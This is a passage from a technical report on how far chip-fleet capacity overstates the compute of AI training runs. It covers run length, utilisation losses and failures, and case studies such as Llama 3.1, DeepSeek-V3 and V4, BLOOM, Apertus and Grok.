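If a run is longer than this, the developer would have done better to start later. The result depends on what improves while the developer waits.

| What improves | Growth rate g, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
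|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

If a developer can add chips during a run, a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay the start, because new money can go into the current run. The training method is harder to change partway through. In an analysis Epoch AI added in May 2026, allowing new chips to join raises the limit on run length from 6.5 to 10.2 months when all three kinds of growth are included.

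The 2022 figures assumed that algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI has since raised that to threefold, with chips giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. The growth rate is the sum of the natural logarithms:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

L = 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90% interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The exact length matters little near the optimum. At these rates, a six-month or one-year run would reach about 94% of the best possible result, and a 90-day run would reach about two-thirds.

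A developer whose fleet quadruples every year has more reason to wait. If it can't add chips mid-run, g is ln 3 + ln 4, or 2.5, and the best length is about 4.8 months. A 90-day run then reaches 90% of the best result and a one-year run only 56%.

The formula simplifies a good deal, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. New chips arrive in generations, so waiting two months often doesn't get a developer better ones. A developer also keeps its chips after the run and can use them for something else. The formula also leaves out developers' desire to release before their rivals. Sevilla and colleagues expect it to fail altogether for a company that rents a small part of a cloud's capacity, since the best plan would be to wait and then rent a great many chips briefly.

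### How long runs have lasted

Measured training runs have lasted from weeks to months. Meta's LLaMA 65B took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s in 2023, according to figures quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). ByteDance ran one job on 9,600 GPUs for three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The same paper says that pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 54 days, but in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 54 days are a snapshot of a longer run.

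Some of the longest runs have been far from the frontier, where developers have fewer chips. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days of training for a 40-billion-parameter model in a family of multilingual European models. One of the shortest recent runs used some of the newest chips. Reflection, an American developer of open models, pretrained its Beam model in 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The main reinforcement learning stage then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs.

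Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) instead uses a full year as the practical limit. For 19 models with known compute and duration, Epoch AI calculated what the same hardware could have done in a year. This one-year figure grew 3.2-fold annually, while the compute that frontier models actually used grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI projected that actual compute would catch up with the one-year figure around 2029, but added that competition between products could stop runs from getting that long.

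If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, the two projected dates imply that a typical frontier run in late 2026 would last between five and a half and seven and a half months. The 90-day reference would then be about half as long as the largest models' runs. This is an extrapolation, and leading developers rarely publish durations that could confirm it.

Assuming that a run lasts a full year gives a safer upper limit, but a much looser one for most runs. If the run lasted 90 days, the one-year assumption makes the ceiling about four times too high.

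### Matching the fleet to the run's dates

A ceiling can also go wrong because the chip count comes from the wrong date. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If growth was steadily exponential, the mid-2024 figure is the geometric mean of the two:

√(103,000 × 386,000) ≈ 200,000 H100e

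For a run that ended in mid-2024, the year-end count is therefore nearly twice the number of chips OpenAI had when the run finished. The average during the run was lower still, at about 170,000 chips for April through June, so the year-end count is 2.3 times too high for a 90-day run in those months. An analyst who also assumed a one-year run would get a ceiling about nine times too high from these two errors alone.

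The chip count should match the dates of the run, not the date of release. Developers test and refine a model after pretraining, and Denain and Wu allowed one quarter between spending and release. If the chip count grows fourfold a year, using the release date inflates it by a factor of 1.4 for a three-month gap, 2 for a six-month gap and 4 for a one-year gap.

Chips that arrive during a run can sometimes join it. For example, Reflection resized its reinforcement learning trainer across five configurations without losing progress. The average fleet over the run is therefore a better match than the fleet on the first day. Interpolation also adds error, because large sites open in blocks and a developer may get half a year's new chips in one month.

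### What lowers utilisation

Chips fall short of their rated speed mainly because they wait for data and for one another. When training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reached 43% MFU on about 8,000 H100s and 41% on 16,000, where each group of chips had less text to process at a time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others. Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

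MFU usually covers only the time when the run is executing training steps. Goodput is the share of total time that goes into steps the final model keeps, which excludes crashes, restarts and work that the developer has to redo. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the two in one formula:

hardware compute = model compute ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Hardware compute here means the computation the chips could have done at full rated speed while the run occupied them. The 40% in the reference ceiling must account for the losses measured by both MFU and goodput, so the comparable figure is MFU multiplied by goodput.

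### Failures and restarts

In most large runs the chips take every step together, so one broken GPU can stop all the others. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of Llama 3.1's pretraining. It had planned 47 of them, for purposes such as software updates, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. GPU problems, including faulty memory, caused 58.7% of the unexpected ones. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

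Training still made progress more than 90% of the time. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives about 37%, so the reference setting fits this run well.

Earlier runs lost much more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a run that should have taken about 25 days but took about 57.

At ByteDance, the three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Across all the company's language model jobs over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one. Failures without a clear error can take much longer to fix. A job that hangs may produce no error message for 30 to 60 minutes, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of tests to find GPUs that were making silent arithmetic errors. Another 9,582 restarts were deliberate, mostly to change the code or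 data.

Larger runs fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs made progress 95–97% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, they put the gap between failures at 18 minutes. A restart took up to 10 of those minutes, leaving as little as 8 (44%) for training. Reconnecting the chips alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs.

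When a GPU fails, Salpekar and colleagues' method stops only the data-parallel group that contains it, while the other groups continue with slightly less text per step. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure to about 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

The 44% may be unusually low. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate at 100,000 GPUs would mean a failure about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes between failures implies that servers in the larger cluster failed almost three times as often.

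| Run | GPUs | MFU | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 41% | over 90% |
| ByteDance job | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | about 100,000 | – | 44% |
| Meta, independent groups | about 98,000 | – | 80% |
| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 18% | 77% |

### A recent run in detail

Beam's pretraining had an MFU of 21% when the run was going smoothly but only 18% on average, because the chips took time to get back to full speed after each restart. Over the 21.9 days, Reflection counted 103 recoveries. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and a further 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

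If each of the 103 recoveries had taken the median time, together they would have taken less than 17 hours. The run lost about five days, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Most of the remaining loss must have come from a few long interruptions and from redoing work done since the model was last saved. After Reflection fixed several problems, productive time rose to 92.3% in the last fifth of the run.

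Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall utilisation of about 14%. The run also used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, while the rest served as spares and did less important work. An outsider counting all 72 would need to assume a utilisation of about 12% to estimate the run's compute correctly. The run was also much shorter than 90 days, so the reference ceiling for its racks is about 14 times the compute that pretraining used, before counting any other chips the company had.

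Beam's MFU is low partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters process any one token, so the chips do relatively little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Developers accept this because such models can reach a given quality with fewer operations. MFU fell further, to 13.7% and then 7.7%, when Reflection trained Beam on longer texts. Some of that fall occurs because the company's count of operations leaves out the arithmetic for relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

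Better results are possible on the same chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 in a benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3. Beam's 21% is about 470 trillion. However, the benchmark used 8-bit arithmetic, while Beam mostly used 16-bit. The benchmark also forced the tokens to spread evenly among the experts, which doesn't happen in ordinary training.

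### Why reinforcement learning scores lower

Most of the chips in reinforcement learning generate text. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must reread its parameters from memory for each one. Processing many requests together lets them share each read, but the arithmetic units are still idle much of the time.

The attempts also differ greatly in length, so chips that finish early sit idle if training can't continue until the last attempt is finished. In the workloads tested for *TAILROLL* (2026), generating attempts took 50–76% of each training step, and the chips were idle for 17–57% of that time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a case in which GPUs spent half their time waiting for the slowest worker. *TIDE* (2026) puts the loss from idle and inefficient chips at 17–40% of all GPU-hours in each step. When models use outside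 tools, GPUs can also sit idle for more than half of the total time while waiting for a slow tool to respond, according to *JigsawRL* (2026).

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting but doesn't end it. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) measured several runs on open models. In one run, the 64 GPUs that updated the model, called the trainer, waited 30% of the time and reached 10.5% MFU. Another 192 GPUs generated attempts, and the system threw away 60% of them. In other runs the trainer waited up to 74% of the time.

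The 10.5% utilisation covers only the 64 GPUs that did the training, a quarter of the run's total. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, while generating one takes two. If the other 192 GPUs had generated only the text that the trainer used, they would have done a third of the trainer's arithmetic on three times as many chips, for a utilisation of about 1.2%. Counting the discarded attempts at full length raises their utilisation to about 3%. Utilisation across all 256 GPUs was therefore roughly 3–5%, which fits the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning, 1–10%. These were small runs with open-source software, so the leading developers may do considerably better.

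How far the ceiling is off depends on how much of the run is reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining runs at 37% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 4%. If each takes half of the chip time, average utilisation is about 20% and the reference ceiling is twice too high. If each accounts for half of the arithmetic, reinforcement learning takes 90% of the chip time, average utilisation falls to about 7%, and the ceiling is more than five times too high.

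### Productivity across a whole fleet

Google has developed a measure of how well its entire TPU fleet turns chip time into useful work. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, call it ML Productivity Goodput and define it as a product of three shares:

ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. Time that chips spend waiting for the rest of their group doesn't count. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which a job makes progress that it saves. Program goodput is the ideal time for the job's arithmetic, at the chips' theoretical peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes, so it resembles MFU. If the three were 95%, 90% and 40%, for example, the fleet would deliver their product, 34% of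 its rated capacity.

Google's scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size. It was highest for very small jobs, which are easy to place, and very large ones, which the scheduler avoids interrupting because they take a long time to restart. Google does not publish the fleet's absolute values for the other two measures. In one favourable case, a language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% of peak speed on 1,024 TPUs after engineers overlapped communication with computation.

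Wongpanich and colleagues also warn against judging a fleet by how busy it looks, because a chip assigned to a job may be waiting for data or running badly written code. New types of chip often start with low program goodput because engineers haven't yet adapted the software to them. This matters for AI developers' fleets, since three-quarters of a fleet that quadruples every year is less than a year old.

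A leaked figure from xAI suggests that these losses can be large. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* describes an internal memo that put the company's MFU at about 11% when it had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called that very low but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. If the 11% is an average over the whole fleet, it includes experiments and the pauses between them, and a final run on the same chips could have had a much higher MFU.

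## Documented runs set against the fleets behind them

Few developers publish both the compute of a training run and the number of chips they own or rent. The best-documented large runs are either a few years old or from developers who release their models openly. They are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used about a thirteenth as much compute as Grok 4.

For each run, the reference ceiling is the fleet in H100e multiplied by 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Where a developer gives no compute figure, the 6 × P × D rule is used to estimate it. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI applies the rule only to the parameters that process each token.

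### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its pretraining compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the 6 × P × D rule for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The run used up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of 24,576. The cluster's reference ceiling is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only twice what the run used.

Meta had announced that its whole fleet would reach the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. A fleet of that size has a ceiling of about 1.85 × 10^27 FLOP, 49 times the compute of the run.

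| Chips counted | H100e | Reference ceiling | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, end of 2024 | 600,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 49 |
| AI lab, end of 2024 | 248,000 | 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 |
| AI lab, mid-2024 | about 124,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 |
| One cluster | 24,576 | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 |
| Chips in the run | 16,384 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 |

The factor first falls from 49 to 20 when chips that ran recommendation systems or were not yet operating are excluded. The lower figure relies on Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's AI lab, and that estimate's 90% interval corresponds to a factor between 10 and 39.

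The second step corrects the date, because Meta released the model five months before the end of the year and the run can't have used chips that arrived in the autumn. The mid-2024 figure is based on the assumption that the lab's fleet grew fourfold in 2024, as it did in 2025, and so doubled in the second half of the year.

The third step, from 10 to 2, removes the lab's other clusters. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a separate cluster with a different kind of network. At about 15 trillion tokens each, they took 7 × 10^24 FLOP together, less than a fifth of what the largest model took. Even if all three models counted as one run, the company-wide ceiling would be 41 times too high.

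Meta chose the model's size using even smaller experiments, which each took between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The full set of 16,384 chips could have finished the largest in about 26 minutes at 40% utilisation. Most of the lab's other chips must have been doing something else, such as serving users, running other experiments or waiting for work.

The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from the run's length and efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips. Doing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that many chip-hours requires an average utilisation of about 35%, close to the 37% implied by Meta's MFU and productive time. The run lasted longer than 78 days because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it.

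Both 2 and 49 are therefore correct for the same model. An outsider can get 49 from Meta's announced total alone, but needs to know which cluster Meta used for the run to get 2.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion process any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The work took 2.788 million GPU-hours:

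- 2.664 million for pretraining
- 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts
- 5,000 for post-training

The 6 × P × D rule puts the run's compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its chip-hours equal 57 days on 2,048 chips. The reference ceiling for those chips alone is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.9 times the run's compute.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours don't require unusually efficient hardware, though some people doubted them because they were so low for such a capable model. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours, but it also took about 11.5 times as many FLOP, mainly because it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Both runs achieved about 33–35% utilisation, measured against the chips' 16-bit rating. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so it used only about 17% of the speed its chips could have reached in that format.

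Epoch AI checked the pretraining hours another way. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which gives 2.66 million GPU-hours for the whole dataset. The report's numbers therefore agree with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek.

Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek make its training more efficient, and internal Nvidia reporting gives the same 2.788 million hours. The chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a committee on competition with China, quotes that reporting in a letter to the Commerce Department. The quoted sentence appears almost word for word in DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it rather than confirming the figure independently.

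### How many chips DeepSeek had

Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, an account of a private meeting, gives the lowest estimate of DeepSeek's fleet. The estimate is around 10,000 older A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, all bought legally. An A100 has about 0.32 times the rated speed of an H100, so this fleet comes to about 6,200 H100e. Its reference ceiling is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 times the compute of V3. The H800s alone would have a ceiling 2.8 times V3's compute.

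Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give a much higher estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. About 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were presumably H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with tighter US export rules. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 50,000 chips come to about 24,500 H100e. The ceiling is then 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23 times the compute of V3.

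Counting all 50,000 GPUs as H100s gives a factor of 47 instead. Patel and colleagues warn against this because people were already quoting their estimate as "50,000 H100s".

The House Select Committee on the CCP said DeepSeek had reportedly used an even larger number, over 60,000 Nvidia chips. Claims Journal (2025) traces the figure to SemiAnalysis, so it isn't an independent estimate. It equals the 50,000 Hopper chips plus the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. Adding the A100s raises the factor only from 23 to 26.

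The disagreement is partly about whether DeepSeek broke the law. The committee said the company might have got its chips by evading export controls, while Geopolitechs insists that the company bought only what the rules allowed. Neither published an inventory that others could check.

Newer evidence weakly supports the low end. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes of a mid-2026 investor meeting. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it had fewer than 10,000 in the spring of 2026, over a year after SemiAnalysis put the number at 50,000.

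DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and "H-series" could mean anything from an H20 to an H200. According to the minutes, DeepSeek also claimed results comparable to those of leading US companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. That fits a larger fleet better, since a twentieth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 87,000 H100e, but the claim may refer to something narrower, such as the compute used for training.

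### The "$6 million" cost

DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. After it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, journalists rounded this to $6 million and often treated it as what DeepSeek had spent to catch up with American developers.

Patel and colleagues call that reading wrong. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to run. They also point out that DeepSeek had to test many ideas before the final run. One, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, took a team several months to develop.

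The two sets of numbers are consistent because DeepSeek's figure covers only the official training run. The company's report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. It also describes post-training in which V3 learned from one of the R1 models, but the 5,000 hours listed for post-training are too few to include training that R1 model.

DeepSeek also priced the run as if it had rented the chips. Buying all 2,048 GPUs would have cost around $66 million at the average price implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates, about $32,000 each. Because DeepSeek could keep using the chips afterward, rental is a fair way to price the 57-day run, but it is a poor estimate of how much money a developer needs to start.

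The shares in Denain and Wu's study allow a rough estimate of the missing research compute. If V3 took 10–23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute for a year, the total was 12–29 million GPU-hours, worth $25–58 million at $2 an hour. That is 4–10 times the famous figure but far below the cost of the servers. Between 1,400 and 3,300 H800s running all year could have supplied those hours, so even the lowest estimate of DeepSeek's fleet is large enough for a normal amount of research.

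### What a ceiling could settle about V3

A developer needs about 1,100 H100e to do 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If DeepSeek had owned or rented only 500 in total, its account of V3 would have been hard to believe. Outside estimates of its fleet are all well above 1,100, so they give no reason to think that DeepSeek exaggerated the size of the run.

In 2025, people suspected DeepSeek of understating the compute of its training run. Fleet capacity does little to settle the question, because a fleet of 24,500 H100e could have done a run 23 times as large as the one DeepSeek reported, and even the low fleet estimate would have allowed one 6 times as large. Knowing which estimate is right wouldn't show which chips DeepSeek used or for how long.

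The published model is better evidence. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, so if its final run took more compute than DeepSeek reported, the company must have trained it on more text. A run that used the larger fleet's entire compute ceiling would have needed about 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the company reported for its next generation in 2026. Outsiders can't count the tokens directly, and a run two or three times the reported size would be harder to rule out. The published model also doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek spent on failed attempts, or on a model from which V3 learned.

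A fleet estimate also doesn't indicate what a developer pays for compute. Two developers with identical chips have the same compute ceiling even if one pays twice as much per hour.

### DeepSeek-V4 and LongCat 2.0

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute |
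|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The compute figures come from the 6 × P × D rule and cover pretraining only. In post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all. V4-Pro's total training compute was therefore higher than the pretraining figure.

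V4-Pro has an overstatement factor of about 6 when compared with the 20,000 H-series chips in the leaked minutes, treated as H100s. But most of those chips arrived after the preview came out, so fewer than 10,000 were available before then, and the factor was less than about 3. That would be very low for a company that also served users and ran experiments, which suggests either that V4-Pro used a large part of the fleet or that the minutes are incomplete.

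Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examines a longer transcript that circulated online. The transcript quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. At roughly 2.5 H100e per B-series chip, those would add 10,000 H100e, but it isn't clear whether the 20,000 in the minutes already includes them. Cunningham thinks the Huawei chips could have served DeepSeek's users and handled much of its post-training, but finds no proof that they were used for any of V4's pretraining.

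DeepSeek's fleet capacity may soon overstate the compute of its training runs by much more than it does now. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. By Cunningham's comparisons with Nvidia chips, each has about half the raw speed of an H100. The new chips would bring the fleet to about 100,000 H100e and raise the overstatement factor for a run the size of V4-Pro to about 32, without any change in how DeepSeek trains its models.

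By contrast, the Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained a single model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham estimates from the model's 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens that the run used about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly the same as V4-Pro.

Meituan didn't name the chip, saying only that memory was the main bottleneck and that each chip had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models. Cunningham therefore assumes an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days.

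The chip ratio is then 1, but the ceiling for the cluster is still 5 to 9 times the compute of the run. The run's length of 33 days accounts for a factor of 2.7. Low utilisation accounts for the rest, because Cunningham assumes an MFU of 30% and productive time of only 40–75%. The result is a range because it is unclear which productive-time value applies to the 33 days. Counting Meituan's whole fleet would raise the factor further.

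### Runs on public supercomputers

Publicly funded supercomputers are a cleaner test because their operators publish exactly which chips they have. The machines also serve no paying chatbot users, and all their chips are at one site on one fast network. If a single training run uses most of the machine, the ceiling set by total capacity should be close to the compute the run used.

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, is the best example, though it is now mainly of historical interest. An international group of researchers trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the run used 384 A100s for about three and a half months and 1,082,990 GPU-hours in total. The group kept another 32 chips in reserve in case some failed.

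The chip-hour total seems to include the spare chips, since dividing it by all 416 chips gives 108 days, which fits the reported duration. Dividing it by 384, without the spares, gives 118 days, or nearly four months.

The 416 A100s had a reference ceiling of 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30–40% utilisation, the run took about 3.4–4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the overstatement factor was between 0.9 and 1.2. At 40% utilisation, the run exceeded the ceiling because it lasted longer than the assumed 90 days. The ceiling covers only the chips reserved for one project, like counting only Meta's cluster, and other users had the rest of Jean Zay.

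For a later run on the same supercomputer, total capacity was a much looser upper bound. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 H100-hours over about three months. By then Jean Zay had added 1,456 H100s, which can supply 12.75 million GPU-hours a year to researchers in many fields. Lucie used about 5% of that annual capacity.

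The reference ceiling for the H100s is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Lucie was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × P × D rule, so the ceiling is 46 times too high. A factor of 5.5 comes from the number of chips used, since the hours amount to an average of 266 chips over 90 days. The remaining factor of 8.5 comes from utilisation of under 5%. The hours may include failed or repeated work that the rule leaves out, or the software may have run inefficiently on the chips. A known inventory at a public site therefore doesn't guarantee a tight ceiling if the run is small and inefficient.

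Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, falls between these two cases. *Apertus* (2025) describes training on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Each GH200 contains a GPU with about the same rated speed as an H100, so the ceiling for Alps is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The larger of the first two models has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ceiling overstates the run's compute by a factor of about 5.

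Energy use gives a second way to measure the run. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), pretraining the first two models took roughly 5 gigawatt-hours at an assumed 560 watts per chip, which implies about 8.9 million GPU-hours, or 38% of what Alps can supply in 90 days. The 70-billion-parameter model accounted for nine-tenths of the arithmetic and probably took about 35% of that capacity. Average utilisation was therefore about 22%, a little over half the reference setting.

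Alps had no paying customers, but a training run still had to share the machine with other research groups. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains that the system's operators use software to divide it so that each scientific field can have services suited to its work.

Much of the academic allocation for the Apertus team's next project, Apertus 1.5, also went to work outside the main runs. The project continued training the earlier models. The team logged about 2 million GPU-hours for the main training stages, including 1.5 million for continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model. That was 22% of the project's allocation of 9 million GPU-hours. The rest covers post-training, evaluation, experiments, idle reservations and some stages missing from the log, so the share for a complete final run would be somewhat higher.

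Some supercomputer training runs use only a small fraction of the machine. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small models on 3,072 of the 127,488 GPU tiles in Aurora, an American supercomputer whose Intel GPUs each contain two tiles. By tile count alone, the machine is about 41 times the size of the run. The team could have used more tiles, since a larger model still ran at about 90% scaling efficiency on 12,288, but training a model with a billion active parameters doesn't require them.

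Unlike companies, supercomputer operators usually advertise speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists and climate scientists need. Alps scored 434 quadrillion FLOP/s on the standard 64-bit test, but its chips have a combined 16-bit rating of 10.6 quintillion, about 24 times as much. A ceiling based on the 64-bit score would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

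### The factors side by side

The table's chip shares for Lucie and Apertus are 90-day averages because they are calculated from GPU-hours. Dashes mark runs with no published chip count.

| Run | Run's compute, FLOP | Fleet counted | Chip share | Reference ceiling, FLOP | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.4–4.5 × 10^23 | 416 reserved A100s | 92% | 4.0 × 10^23 | about 1 |
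| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | One cluster, 24,576 H100s | 67% | 7.6 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's AI lab, 248,000 H100e | 7% | 7.6 × 10^26 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | All of Meta, 600,000 H100e | 3% | 1.8 × 10^27 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Low estimate, 6,200 H100e | 33% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | High estimate, 24,500 H100e | 8% | 7.5 × 10^25 | 23 |
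| Lucie 7B | 9.7 × 10^22 | Jean Zay, 1,456 H100s | 18% | 4.5 × 10^24 | 46 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | Alps, 10,752 GH200s | about 35% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Before May 2026, under 10,000 H100e | – | under 3.1 × 10^25 | under 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | July 2026, 20,000 H100e | – | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| LongCat 2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10^25 | One cluster, 50,000 Chinese chips | 100% | 5–9 × 10^25 | 5–9 |

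## Outside estimates for closed models and what developers later disclosed

Outsiders often estimate a closed model's training compute from the size of the cluster where the developer probably trained it. Such an estimate can't be used to test a fleet ceiling, because both figures are calculated from counts of the same chips. The ratio between them only reflects the analyst's guesses about how many chips the run used and for how long.

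### Grok and Colossus

xAI's models illustrate the problem. In April 2025, two months after xAI released Grok 3, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, put the company's cluster at 200,000 H100s and growing. (The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.) Suppose an analyst assumes that Grok 3 used half of that cluster for 120 days at 40% utilisation. The estimate comes to 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster's reference ceiling is 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the overstatement factor is 1.5.

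But that 1.5 is only (200,000 ÷ 100,000) × (90 ÷ 120), so the analyst would get the same answer even if xAI had trained Grok 3 on 30,000 chips.

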